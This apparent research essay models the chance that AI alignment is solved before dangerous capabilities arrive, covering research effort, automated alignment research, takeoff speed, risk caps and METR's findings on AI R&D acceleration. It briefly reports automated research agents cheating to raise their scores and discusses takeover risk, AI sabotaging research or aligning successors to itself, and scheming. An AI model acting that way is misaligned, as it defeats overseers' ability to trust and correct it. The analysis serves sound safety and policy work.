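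None of this helps much with alignment, because we can observe only one civilisation and can't compare it with others that had more researchers or a different kind of AI. If people solve alignment in time, that outcome will be consistent with an S of either 90% or 5%. Any assumption about how D and T are related has to rest on arguments about the technology.

### Reporting success for each arrival time and level of effort

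A forecaster can keep most of the lost information by giving the chance of success separately for each arrival time and level of effort. For the worked example, the result looks like this:

| Arrival time | 500 researcher-years a year | 1,000 a year | 2,000 a year | 4,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0 | 1/3 × 0 = 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 years | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 25 years | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
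| S, if the three times are equally likely | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 |

Only the bottom row depends on the forecaster's timeline. A reader who thinks dangerous capabilities will almost certainly arrive in ten years can use the ten-year row instead. If new evidence shortens the timeline, the forecaster needs to recalculate only the bottom row, unless the evidence also changes what kind of AI to expect.

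The table also distinguishes the two versions of the example that had the same S. At 1,000 researcher-years a year, the original problem has a 0, 1/3 or 2/3 chance of being solved in time if dangerous capabilities arrive in 4, 10 or 25 years. For the halved problem, the chances are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The halved problem is easier, and the two versions had the same S only because the forecaster expected less time to solve it.

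Such a table can mislead when it is used to judge a delay. The 25-year row gives the chance of success if dangerous capabilities turn out to take 25 years. Suppose they would normally take that long because current methods stop improving and developers have to invent new ones. If a treaty instead held back current methods for 25 years, researchers would have spent all that time on the systems they needed to align, and their chance of success might be much higher than the figure in that row. This problem doesn't arise if D and T are independent, as in the example.

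Bostrom uses a function of this kind to ask when people should launch superintelligence, judging only by the interests of people alive today. In the model, the risk of catastrophe depends on the launch date, the initial risk and the speed of safety progress. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress usually does too, because waiting achieves little while people go on dying of other causes. Long delays are most worthwhile when the speed of progress is between these extremes. Someone who knew only the risk at the expected launch date couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

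Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) collects a separate forecast of existential risk for each of five arrival periods, from 2022–2024 to 2060–2099. It doesn't separate levels of effort, so a lower risk for later arrivals could reflect extra years of work, a larger field or a different kind of AI.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) varies both time and effort. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7%. Plan B has one to three years, secured by the US government, and Plan C has only the leading company's head start of two to nine months. For Plan E, which has the least political will, Greenblatt's estimate is 75%. These estimates are more useful than a single average because readers can judge for themselves how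 likely each plan is. But time and political will both decrease from one plan to the next, so the figures can't show how much of the extra risk comes from each.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* changes one input at a time, though it estimates the share of the work completed rather than a probability. It guesses that 10–20% of the work is done so far, and the higher end leaves out laborious routine work that AI might take over. If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, 25–50% of the work will be done in five years. With growth of 50% a year, 40–80% would be. Extending the same arithmetic, researchers would finish in about nine to thirteen years at the slower rate and about six to eight at the faster one. Faster growth could therefore determine whether they finish in time if dangerous capabilities are ten years away. If those capabilities are two years away, faster growth would hardly matter,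 because only 16–31% of the work would be done instead of 14–29%.

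## Safety research effort and how much of it counts

The formula for S requires an estimate of accumulated work, W, which can't be made from a count of researchers alone. Researchers need computing power for their experiments. Their work has to be good and apply to the AI systems that companies eventually build, and some of it has to happen in a particular order.

### From effort to useful work

One way to estimate W is to add up the useful work from each year:

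W(t) = Σ q_s × E_s^λ, summed over the years s = 1 to t

E_s is the effort in year s (people and the computing power they use) as a multiple of this year's effort. q_s is the useful work that this year's amount of effort would produce in year s, so it rises when research gets better or more relevant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how quickly extra effort loses value. Doubling the effort produces twice as much progress if λ is 1, and less than twice as much if λ is below 1.

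There are good reasons to expect a λ below 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* compares research with ordinary production. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing of value, because everyone can already use the first team's results. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

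Luck can have the same effect. Suppose a field tries many ideas each year, only the best one matters, and ideas ten times as good are a hundred times as rare. The expected value of the best idea then grows roughly with the square root of the number of ideas tried, so λ is 0.5. If ideas ten times as good were only slightly more than ten times as rare, λ would be close to 1.

With a λ of 0.5, doubling the researchers raises yearly progress by about 41%, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. Doubling the time doubles total progress if effort and quality stay the same. A field would need four times as many researchers to finish in half the time, so the same work would take twice as many researcher-years.

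In the earlier example, dangerous capabilities arrive in 4, 10 or 25 years, the field does 1,000 researcher-years of useful work a year, and S is 1/3. If all the arrival times double, S rises to 5/9. If the number of researchers doubles instead, useful work rises to about 1,410 researcher-years a year and S rises only to 4/9. The λ of 0.5 used here is an illustration, and the true value probably differs between kinds of research.

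How much past research counts can also change as AI technology changes. Before ChatGPT, many alignment researchers worried that developers would have to write human values into an AI's training objective by hand. In *How hard a problem is alignment?*, Roger Dearnaley argues that this problem has largely disappeared, because language models learn a great deal about human values from text. (Making a model care about those values remains a separate problem.) Research on writing values by hand therefore adds little to W if dangerous AI is based on language models, but it could matter again if companies switch to a different technology.

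### Work that has to happen in order

The formula puts no limit on how fast a large enough field can go. With a λ of 0.5, 625 times as many researchers would do 25 years of work in one year. That is implausible for research in which each step depends on the one before.

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 are four projects that can run at the same time but take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. A discovery that brings AGI two years closer would make success impossible, even if it also completed all 900 researcher-years of parallel work.

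Soares was criticising researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying it helps alignment even more. The numbers are invented, but Soares does expect time for sequential work to be the scarce resource. Many people can study the behaviour of existing models in parallel. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more sequential, because a generation of researchers may have to learn a flawed theory before somebody sees how to replace it. If alignment needs several rounds of this, a rush of talented people in the last five years before dangerous AI arrives won't be enough.

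A forecaster can allow for this by adding a second condition for success, that the longest sequence of dependent steps can be finished by the time dangerous capabilities arrive. If every version of the problem in the earlier example includes a 12-year sequence, only the 25-year arrival time is long enough, so S can't exceed 1/3 however many people the field hires.

People disagree about whether alignment contains such a sequence. Dearnaley thinks alignment will probably resemble air safety or nuclear safety, where engineers add one precaution after another and fix the gaps. Much of that work can happen in parallel. But he can't rule out a missing theory, and he notes that engineers couldn't have made steam engines safe without most of thermodynamics. A commenter on Soares's note doubted that all years are equally valuable, and thought the key period runs from when people understand the basic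 shape of AGI until strong superintelligence arrives.

Even purely experimental research takes some time that more money or chips can't remove. As Epoch AI's essay points out, experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some must be run one after another. Researchers also can't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once, because a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions even if each parameter could take only two values.

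### Estimates of the work done so far

In 2022, McAleese made an early estimate of the speed of progress, guessing that the risk was 50% and would fall by about one percentage point a year for fifty years. The starting figure lies between the 90% or more that might have applied if nobody had worked on alignment, and Ord's 10%, which assumes far more work than anyone had done by 2022.

The straight line is also a guess. McAleese expected progress to slow because the easiest discoveries would come first, but he also expected a growing field and more relevant research to speed it up. The line is right only if these effects roughly cancel out.

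McAleese considered an estimate acceptable if it was within a factor of ten of the truth, because the aim was to compare AI with other existential risks, which differ by far more than that. That margin is far too wide for S. If research were estimated to remove one point a year, the true rate could be anywhere from ten points to a tenth of a point, and the work could take anywhere from five years to five hundred.

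Dearnaley tried to measure the amount of work instead, by comparing alignment with older engineering problems:

| Field | Estimated person-years | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 | Safety and alignment work in companies, universities, government and elsewhere |
| Steam-engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Research, safety codes and boiler inspections |
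| Rocketry through Apollo, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | All the engineering, including work unrelated to safety |

These figures are rough and came largely from language models. For AI safety, Dearnaley asked Claude and ChatGPT for several estimates and kept the lowest minimum and the highest maximum. Most of the estimates were based on McAleese's later count of full-time safety researchers. When the models also did their own research, Claude's estimates fell between 4,500 and 12,000, and ChatGPT's between 9,000 and 26,000. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the difference.

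The three rows also measure different things. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000–20,000 of the person-years in the steam-engine estimate. Without them, Dearnaley's figures leave 2,600–9,500 person-years, so AI safety may already have received more research than steam-engine safety ever did. The comparison also fails for P vs. NP, which remains unsolved after 55 years and, by another of Dearnaley's estimates, only 3,000–6,000 person-years of work by mathematicians.

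Dearnaley placed alignment between steam engines and Apollo by comparing how far each field had got after similar effort. His middle estimate for AI safety is about 10,000 person-years of work. Steam-engine safety had received that much by the 1880s, when it was close to finished, and rocketry by about 1950, when a Moon landing still seemed decades away. Alignment seems to him less complete than steam-engine safety was at that point, but more advanced than rocketry was. He estimates that it is 10–20% done, which he calls a gut feeling, though he is fairly certain that it hasn't reached 40%.

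### Dearnaley's two claims

Dearnaley's claim about difficulty, that alignment lies somewhere between steam-engine safety and Apollo, doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

Dearnaley's claim that the field very likely won't finish in time also depends on his timeline of 5–20 years and on the field's growth of about 20% a year. Someone who expects superintelligence in forty years could accept his estimate of the difficulty and still expect the field to finish well before then. Dearnaley thinks things might turn out well if the field has ten years, grows much faster, and faces a problem closer in difficulty to steam engines than to Apollo.

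His projection also assumes that each person-year adds as much as the last (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5 and the field has always grown by 20% a year, the work will be 16–32% done in five years rather than 25–50%, and finishing it will take about 18–25 years rather than 9–13.

The value of λ matters even more for Dearnaley's main proposal, which is to more than double the field's growth rate, to 50% a year. If λ is 1, this raises the share completed in five years to 40–80%, but if λ is 0.5, the share rises only from 16–32% to 18–36%. A funder who accepted all of Dearnaley's other numbers would still need to know λ before deciding whether to spend money on faster growth or on gaining more time.

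### AI systems as alignment researchers

None of these projections includes much work by AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers automation important because there may be a huge amount of difficult work to do in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. His essay focuses on an "alignment MVP", his term for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

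The best results so far come from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They gave AI agents ten measurable failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and checked its scores on three to five benchmarks. For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

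The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop ideas and submitted 30 covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

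The contest favored the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. But in separate runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so the researchers' guidance added little on these tasks.

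In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests the approach isn't limited to small models, at least for failures an audit can detect.

AI is also getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems, measuring how much computing power each needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Such a skill would raise q in the formula for W. But the problems came from general AI research, so the same skill could also bring dangerous capabilities closer.

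### Where AI judgement is weaker

In both experiments, a score showed whether an idea had worked. Alignment researchers often have no such score, for instance when they decide which project would most reduce the risk from future systems.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, counting a choice as correct if it matched the preference of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

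With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time, so Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of skill. A commenter on a forum post about TASTE objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used little computation and couldn't search the web.

Humans also find it hard to judge proposals. Baig and colleagues included only pairs that researchers had discussed, felt strongly about and given clearly different scores. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was just 53%. If experts can hardly agree on which proposals are good, it is difficult to train an AI to choose good ones or to check whether it has.

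Unreliable judgement becomes more dangerous as AI does more of the research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. One reason, explained in a forum version of the paper, is that agents share weights, training and data, so they may all make the same mistake. If ten reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they are copies with the same blind spot.

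### How much AI labour should count

The simplest way to count AI labour would be by the hour. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, and a human researcher cost $150, so the same money bought about 37 times as many agent hours as human hours.

With a λ of 0.5, though, 37 times the hours would produce only about six times the progress, even if an agent's hour were as good as a person's. AI agents may also have a lower λ than people because they tend to have the same ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95% did.

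Correlated errors reduce the count further when agents judge research. If n agents have equally reliable judgements and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, averaging their judgements is as accurate as averaging those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are about as accurate as ten independent ones, and adding more makes almost no difference.

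People also have to check the results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes in dense jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened, and the agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in only 2.4% of their 1,601 methods, and none of it affected the methods they reported. But reviewing every method for an hour would take one person about forty working weeks.

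Results from general office work are another reason not to treat a model as a full staff member. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

AI labour should count heavily where a trusted test can separate good work from bad, and much less where people still have to judge the results. Suppose 40,000 researcher-years of work remain and people do 1,000 a year, so the work would take them 40 years alone. If AI instantly did the 90% that is easiest to test, people could finish the rest in 4 years. If they also had to check the AI's work, and checking took a tenth as long as doing it themselves, they would need 7.6 years. If AI could do only half of the work, they would need 20 years even with no checking.

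## Takeoff speed and the work done close to the deadline

Two worlds can have the same arrival date, the same alignment problem and the same number of researchers, and still differ in S. Suppose dangerous capabilities arrive in ten years in both, but AI systems similar to the dangerous ones exist for the last five years in the slow-takeoff world and only the last six months in the fast one. Researchers do 1,000 researcher-years of useful work a year until those systems appear, and four times as much afterwards because they can study the systems and use them as assistants. By the deadline they have done 25,000 researcher-years in the slow world and 11,500 in the fast one. If the required work is equally likely to be 4,500, 18,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier example, S is 2/3 in the slow world and 1/3 in the fast one.

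Two worlds can have the same AI arrival dates but different takeoff speeds. Takeoff speed determines how long researchers can study and use systems close to the dangerous ones, so a forecaster needs to estimate it as well as the arrival dates.

### Less time but more labour

The example probably understates S in the fast world, because it assumes the same fourfold increase in both worlds. A takeoff is usually fast because AI does much of the research, and some of that AI could work on alignment. To raise S to 2/3 in the fast world, researchers and their AI systems would have to work at seventeen times the original rate for the last six months, which might be possible with thousands of copies of a capable AI.

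The effect of a fast takeoff on the chance of success depends largely on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. If both go ten times as fast, ten years of capability progress takes one year, but researchers also do ten years of safety work in that year. They do as much safety work at each level of capability as they would have in a slow takeoff. If capability research goes ten times as fast but safety research only three times as fast, they do three years of safety work in that year instead of ten.

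Safety research may well lag, because people still have to check much of the AI's work and some experiments have to run one after another. The most capable assistants also arrive last, when a misaligned one could do the most damage. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, partly to delay the point at which AI could sabotage the research or align the next model to itself.

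### The 75% and 40% example

The AI Futures Project also gives an example in which, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding (the Automated Coder) to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time is 75%. If the government instead has outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running and caps it, the chance falls to about 40% and the US stays ahead of China, which the group thinks would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

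The group offers these judgments "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

The 40% corresponds to an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, which gives a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months. But if the companies met the monthly cap by stretching the takeoff to 30 months, the same average would give a combined risk of about 60%, so the cap limits the total risk only if the takeoff doesn't last too long.

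### Gan's model of a takeoff

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model around this example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model covers a leading AI lab's progress from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts. At full speed, the lab uses 45% of its computing power, or compute, to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

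The lab's total compute doubles every six months. Its models also speed up capability research, making it ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff for the same amount of compute. Together, the models and the extra compute increase research speed 28-fold in 18 months, and the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet:

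hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−N)

Here h is the danger of operating the current model for a month, k is the danger of each unit of capability gained, and v is the capability gained per month. N is the stock of safety knowledge, which safety research builds up. Knowledge reduces both kinds of danger, and adding about 0.69 to N halves the hazard.

Gan compares the two dangers to those of climbing a mountain. Cold and thin air are more dangerous the longer a climber stays high up, while the danger of a fall depends on the distance climbed. A slower climber spends more days in the cold and is just as likely to fall. Similarly, a lab that slows down spends more months operating each model and still has to take every step to a stronger one. If its safety research achieves nothing in the extra time, the total risk goes up.

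Hazards add up over time. If the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so the example's 75% means a total of about 1.39. Gan chooses h and k to produce this total at full speed. Both rise steeply with capability, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. The other quarter gives a 29% chance of catastrophe before those months, which an S defined only at the end of the takeoff would not count.

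Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. Gan infers a figure from the example by treating the risk cap as a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual rate. For the pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research must reduce all later hazard by 8.3%. This figure, which Gan calls the fitted productivity, is only as reliable as the two illustrative percentages used to calculate it. If the example had put the risk under the cap at 60%, the same calculation would give about 3.6% a month.

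### How much safety research a risk limit requires

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. The risk limit is a combined hazard of 0.049 a month for the three companies, or about 1.6% a month each. The delay limit is twelve months, roughly the time China would need to catch up, so the takeoff can last at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times.

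A lab can't do this quickly just by giving safety research more compute. Gan assumes that half of a lab's usual learning comes from studying models it has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 100%, a twentyfold increase, therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

At that speed and the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months available. If safety research is half as productive, the reduction takes at least 34.4 months, and no plan can satisfy both promises. The reduction can fit within 30 months only if productivity is at least 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value.

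Even a productivity of 0.57 might not be enough, because the calculation assigns all the compute to safety research for the full 30 months, which would leave none to build the final model. It also leaves out the danger of advancing to stronger models.

### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a plan called "learn-then-replay". For the first twelve months, the lab stops capability research, stops serving customers and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule exactly one year late.

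In the second stage, the lab can use most of its compute for safety research because its total compute has kept growing. After a year it has four times as much, so it can match the original pace of capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until the takeoff ends in month 30.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. It leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe at the fitted productivity and an 8% risk at 0.69 times that. The 75% risk at full speed also assumes the fitted productivity. If research were less productive and the models equally dangerous, the full-speed risk would be higher, so at 0.69 the plan reduces risk by more than the drop from 75% to 8% suggests.

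Most of this protection comes from keeping the hazard far below the monthly limit for most of the takeoff. Under the plan, the hazard reaches the limit only at the end, and only if productivity is as low as 0.69. If it stayed at the limit for all 30 months, the risk of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed.

Safety delays service to customers until month 30, and over five years they lose about 13% of the value they would have received. If the regulator can rule out anything below the fitted productivity, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces that loss to 4.1% but leaves an 8% risk instead of 2%.

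### When extra time is worth most

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down late in the takeoff is most valuable, because moving too quickly is riskier then and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Gan gets the opposite result in the main version of the model. If the lab otherwise follows its full-speed schedule, an extra month at the start does the most good, and an extra month after about month 16 raises the total risk. By then the lab's current AI is dangerous to operate, and little later hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

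The disagreement comes largely from the assumptions. In Gan's main version, better AI makes capability research ten times as fast but doesn't make safety research more productive, so the model leaves out most of the benefit of AI labour. Gan also tries a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge no longer applies by the end. In that version, the best time to start a twelve-month pause is after nine months, but waiting until then instead of starting immediately only reduces the risk from 30% to 27%.

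Gan also assumes that a paused lab keeps operating its latest AI. The AI Futures Project thinks a lab that catches its AI trying to make the next one loyal to itself should instead withdraw the current one and wait until the lab has good protections. Withdrawing it would remove much of the danger that makes late pauses look harmful in Gan's model.

In learn-then-replay, the compute that builds up during a pause is useful because the lab sticks to its original schedule. If the pause collapses, the same compute could make the takeoff much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines this danger in the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China agreement (a different Plan A from Greenblatt's). The agreement would pause software progress from about 2030, while total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in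 compute makes the takeoff about five times as fast. If the agreement failed in 2033, a takeoff that would have taken a year could take about two weeks.

A delay can therefore raise S by giving researchers more years, but it can also lower S by leaving them less time with the most relevant systems. Forethought thinks losing that time would be a small drawback for someone already very pessimistic, but a serious one for someone who expected a slow takeoff and a 10% risk of extinction without the agreement.

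### One headline risk, very different returns to research

Gan's model also shows that a single risk estimate is a poor guide to the value of safety research. In one set of calculations, Gan varies the productivity of safety research while keeping the risk from full-speed development at 75%. The table shows the remaining risk under two plans that each delay development by up to a year. The first limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and gives safety research 25%. The second pauses capability research for twelve months and gives its compute to safety research.

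| Productivity of safety research (fitted value = 1) | Risk at full speed | Risk with fixed compute shares | Risk with a pause for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 16% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 7% | 10% |

The risk at full speed can stay the same because Gan adjusts how dangerous the models are. At the fitted productivity, the final model would have a hazard of 5.6 a month without safety knowledge, and the research done at full speed reduces this to 1.2. If research is only a quarter as productive, the hazard without safety knowledge must start at about 1.8 a month to end up at 1.2. The 75% could therefore describe very dangerous models and productive research, or less dangerous models and research that helps much less.

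The same ambiguity arose when halving both the required work and the arrival times left S unchanged. An estimate of 75% risk doesn't determine whether a year's delay would reduce the risk to 60% or to 7%.

A cap on monthly risk can increase total risk when research is unproductive. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, Gan's version of the cap slows development enough to delay the takeoff by more than four years. The monthly risk is lower, but it lasts so much longer that the total risk rises by 20 percentage points.

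The model has no point at which alignment is solved, so S needs a definition. Suppose "solved" means the lab knows enough to stay below Gan's monthly limit until it builds AI that beats top experts. With the original h and k, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of at least 0.69. Going at full speed needs about 3.1, because the lab has less time and gives safety research only 5% of its compute.

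Suppose a forecaster thinks safety productivity is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 times the fitted value. S is then zero at full speed and 2/3 with learn-then-replay. A study that ruled out the lowest value would raise S to 1 with learn-then-replay but leave it at zero at full speed. The value of learning about safety productivity therefore depends on the lab's plans, which depend on political choices as well as technology.

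### A slower takeoff and the model's limits

Takeoff could last much longer than 18 months. In the AI Futures Project forecasts that Gan cites, the median for this period ranges from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentile ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Gan repeats the calculations for a takeoff that takes 36 months at full speed. The minimum productivity that any plan needs falls from 0.57 to 0.50, and the productivity that learn-then-replay needs falls from 0.69 to 0.59. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a risk of 0.5% instead of 2%. But customers lose 43% of the five-year value instead of 13%, because they now wait 48 months for service.

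Doubling the length of the takeoff may seem to help surprisingly little because Gan again sets the full-speed risk at 75%. If a lab has twice as long to do safety research and still faces the same risk, its models must be more dangerous. In the slower version, safety research has to reduce the hazard of operating the final model about 254-fold instead of 57-fold. The calculation shows that most of Gan's conclusions hold for a slower takeoff, but it doesn't measure how much safer a slower takeoff would be if the models were equally dangerous.

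Several of the model's other assumptions are optimistic. In the main version, everything researchers learn from early AI models still applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value by the end, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. Another assumption is that the danger ends when the lab builds AI that beats top experts, because such an AI, if still under control, can help align its successors.

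Gan also assumes that the lab obeys the regulator and that assessors can measure the hazard. The regulator must be able to tell safety research from capability research, which the AI Futures Project expects to be very difficult. Gan models the rival only as a fixed twelve-month limit, although a real rival could speed up, slow down or steal the leader's work.

Some assumptions may be too pessimistic. If safety research benefits from the lab's growing compute the way capability research does, the plan with fixed compute shares leaves a risk of about 4% instead of 16%.

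### How much AI is speeding up research now

The best public evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at one company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

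Scores on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

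Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If safety research also went twice as fast over the same period, S may not have changed, but METR's estimate covers only capabilities.

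A doubling is also far from the 28-fold increase in Gan's model, though the Automated Coder, where the model starts, may still be some way off. Whether the acceleration will continue matters more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors), summarises METR as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it requires each improvement in AI to keep speeding up the next. If it is right, researchers have very little time left to study systems close to the dangerous ones.

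Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is about twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, although METR agrees that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

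Google DeepMind's evidence is less consistent. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration in the company's AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate.

At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying the process runs on its own. The interview came more than a month after the report, so the situation may have changed. Both statements could also be true, since AI can help a lab improve and release its models without making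 the capability index rise faster than before.

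## A property of the world or of collective choices

How much AI speeds up safety research depends partly on the technology and partly on how much computing power companies give to that research. The other inputs to S also depend on both the world and people's choices. How a system behaves after a given kind of training is a property of the world, but people decide which systems to build, how many researchers to hire and when to stop.

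### Problem profiles and competence profiles

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes between a *problem profile* and a *competence profile*. The problem profile is the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, such as which training methods lead a model to scheme (to pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals) and how much competitiveness a company loses by keeping its AI's reasoning readable to humans. Nobody controls these facts, and people are uncertain about them. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles our civilization would cope with. Carlsmith considers it much more "up to us" because it depends on safety research, risk evaluation and restraint, and more generally on how well institutions and public debate work.

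To get the overall chance of coping, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each problem profile by the chance of coping with it, then adds up the results:

P(coping) = Σ P(profile i) × P(coping | profile i)

For Carlsmith, coping means avoiding a loss of control, even at the price of giving up some benefits of superintelligence. That is broader than S, but S has the same structure. Here is an invented example with three profiles:

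| Problem profile | Probability | Chance of coping now | Chance of coping with more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 95% | 99% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Hard | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | | 54.5% | 71.7% |

Fifteen of the seventeen points gained come from the medium profile. Carlsmith similarly advises raising competence wherever that adds most to the total, rather than trying to guarantee safety in the worst case. In one of his worst cases, a breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that can easily take over the world. Preparing for that could require a very coercive world government. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to strategies that amount to accepting death if it is.

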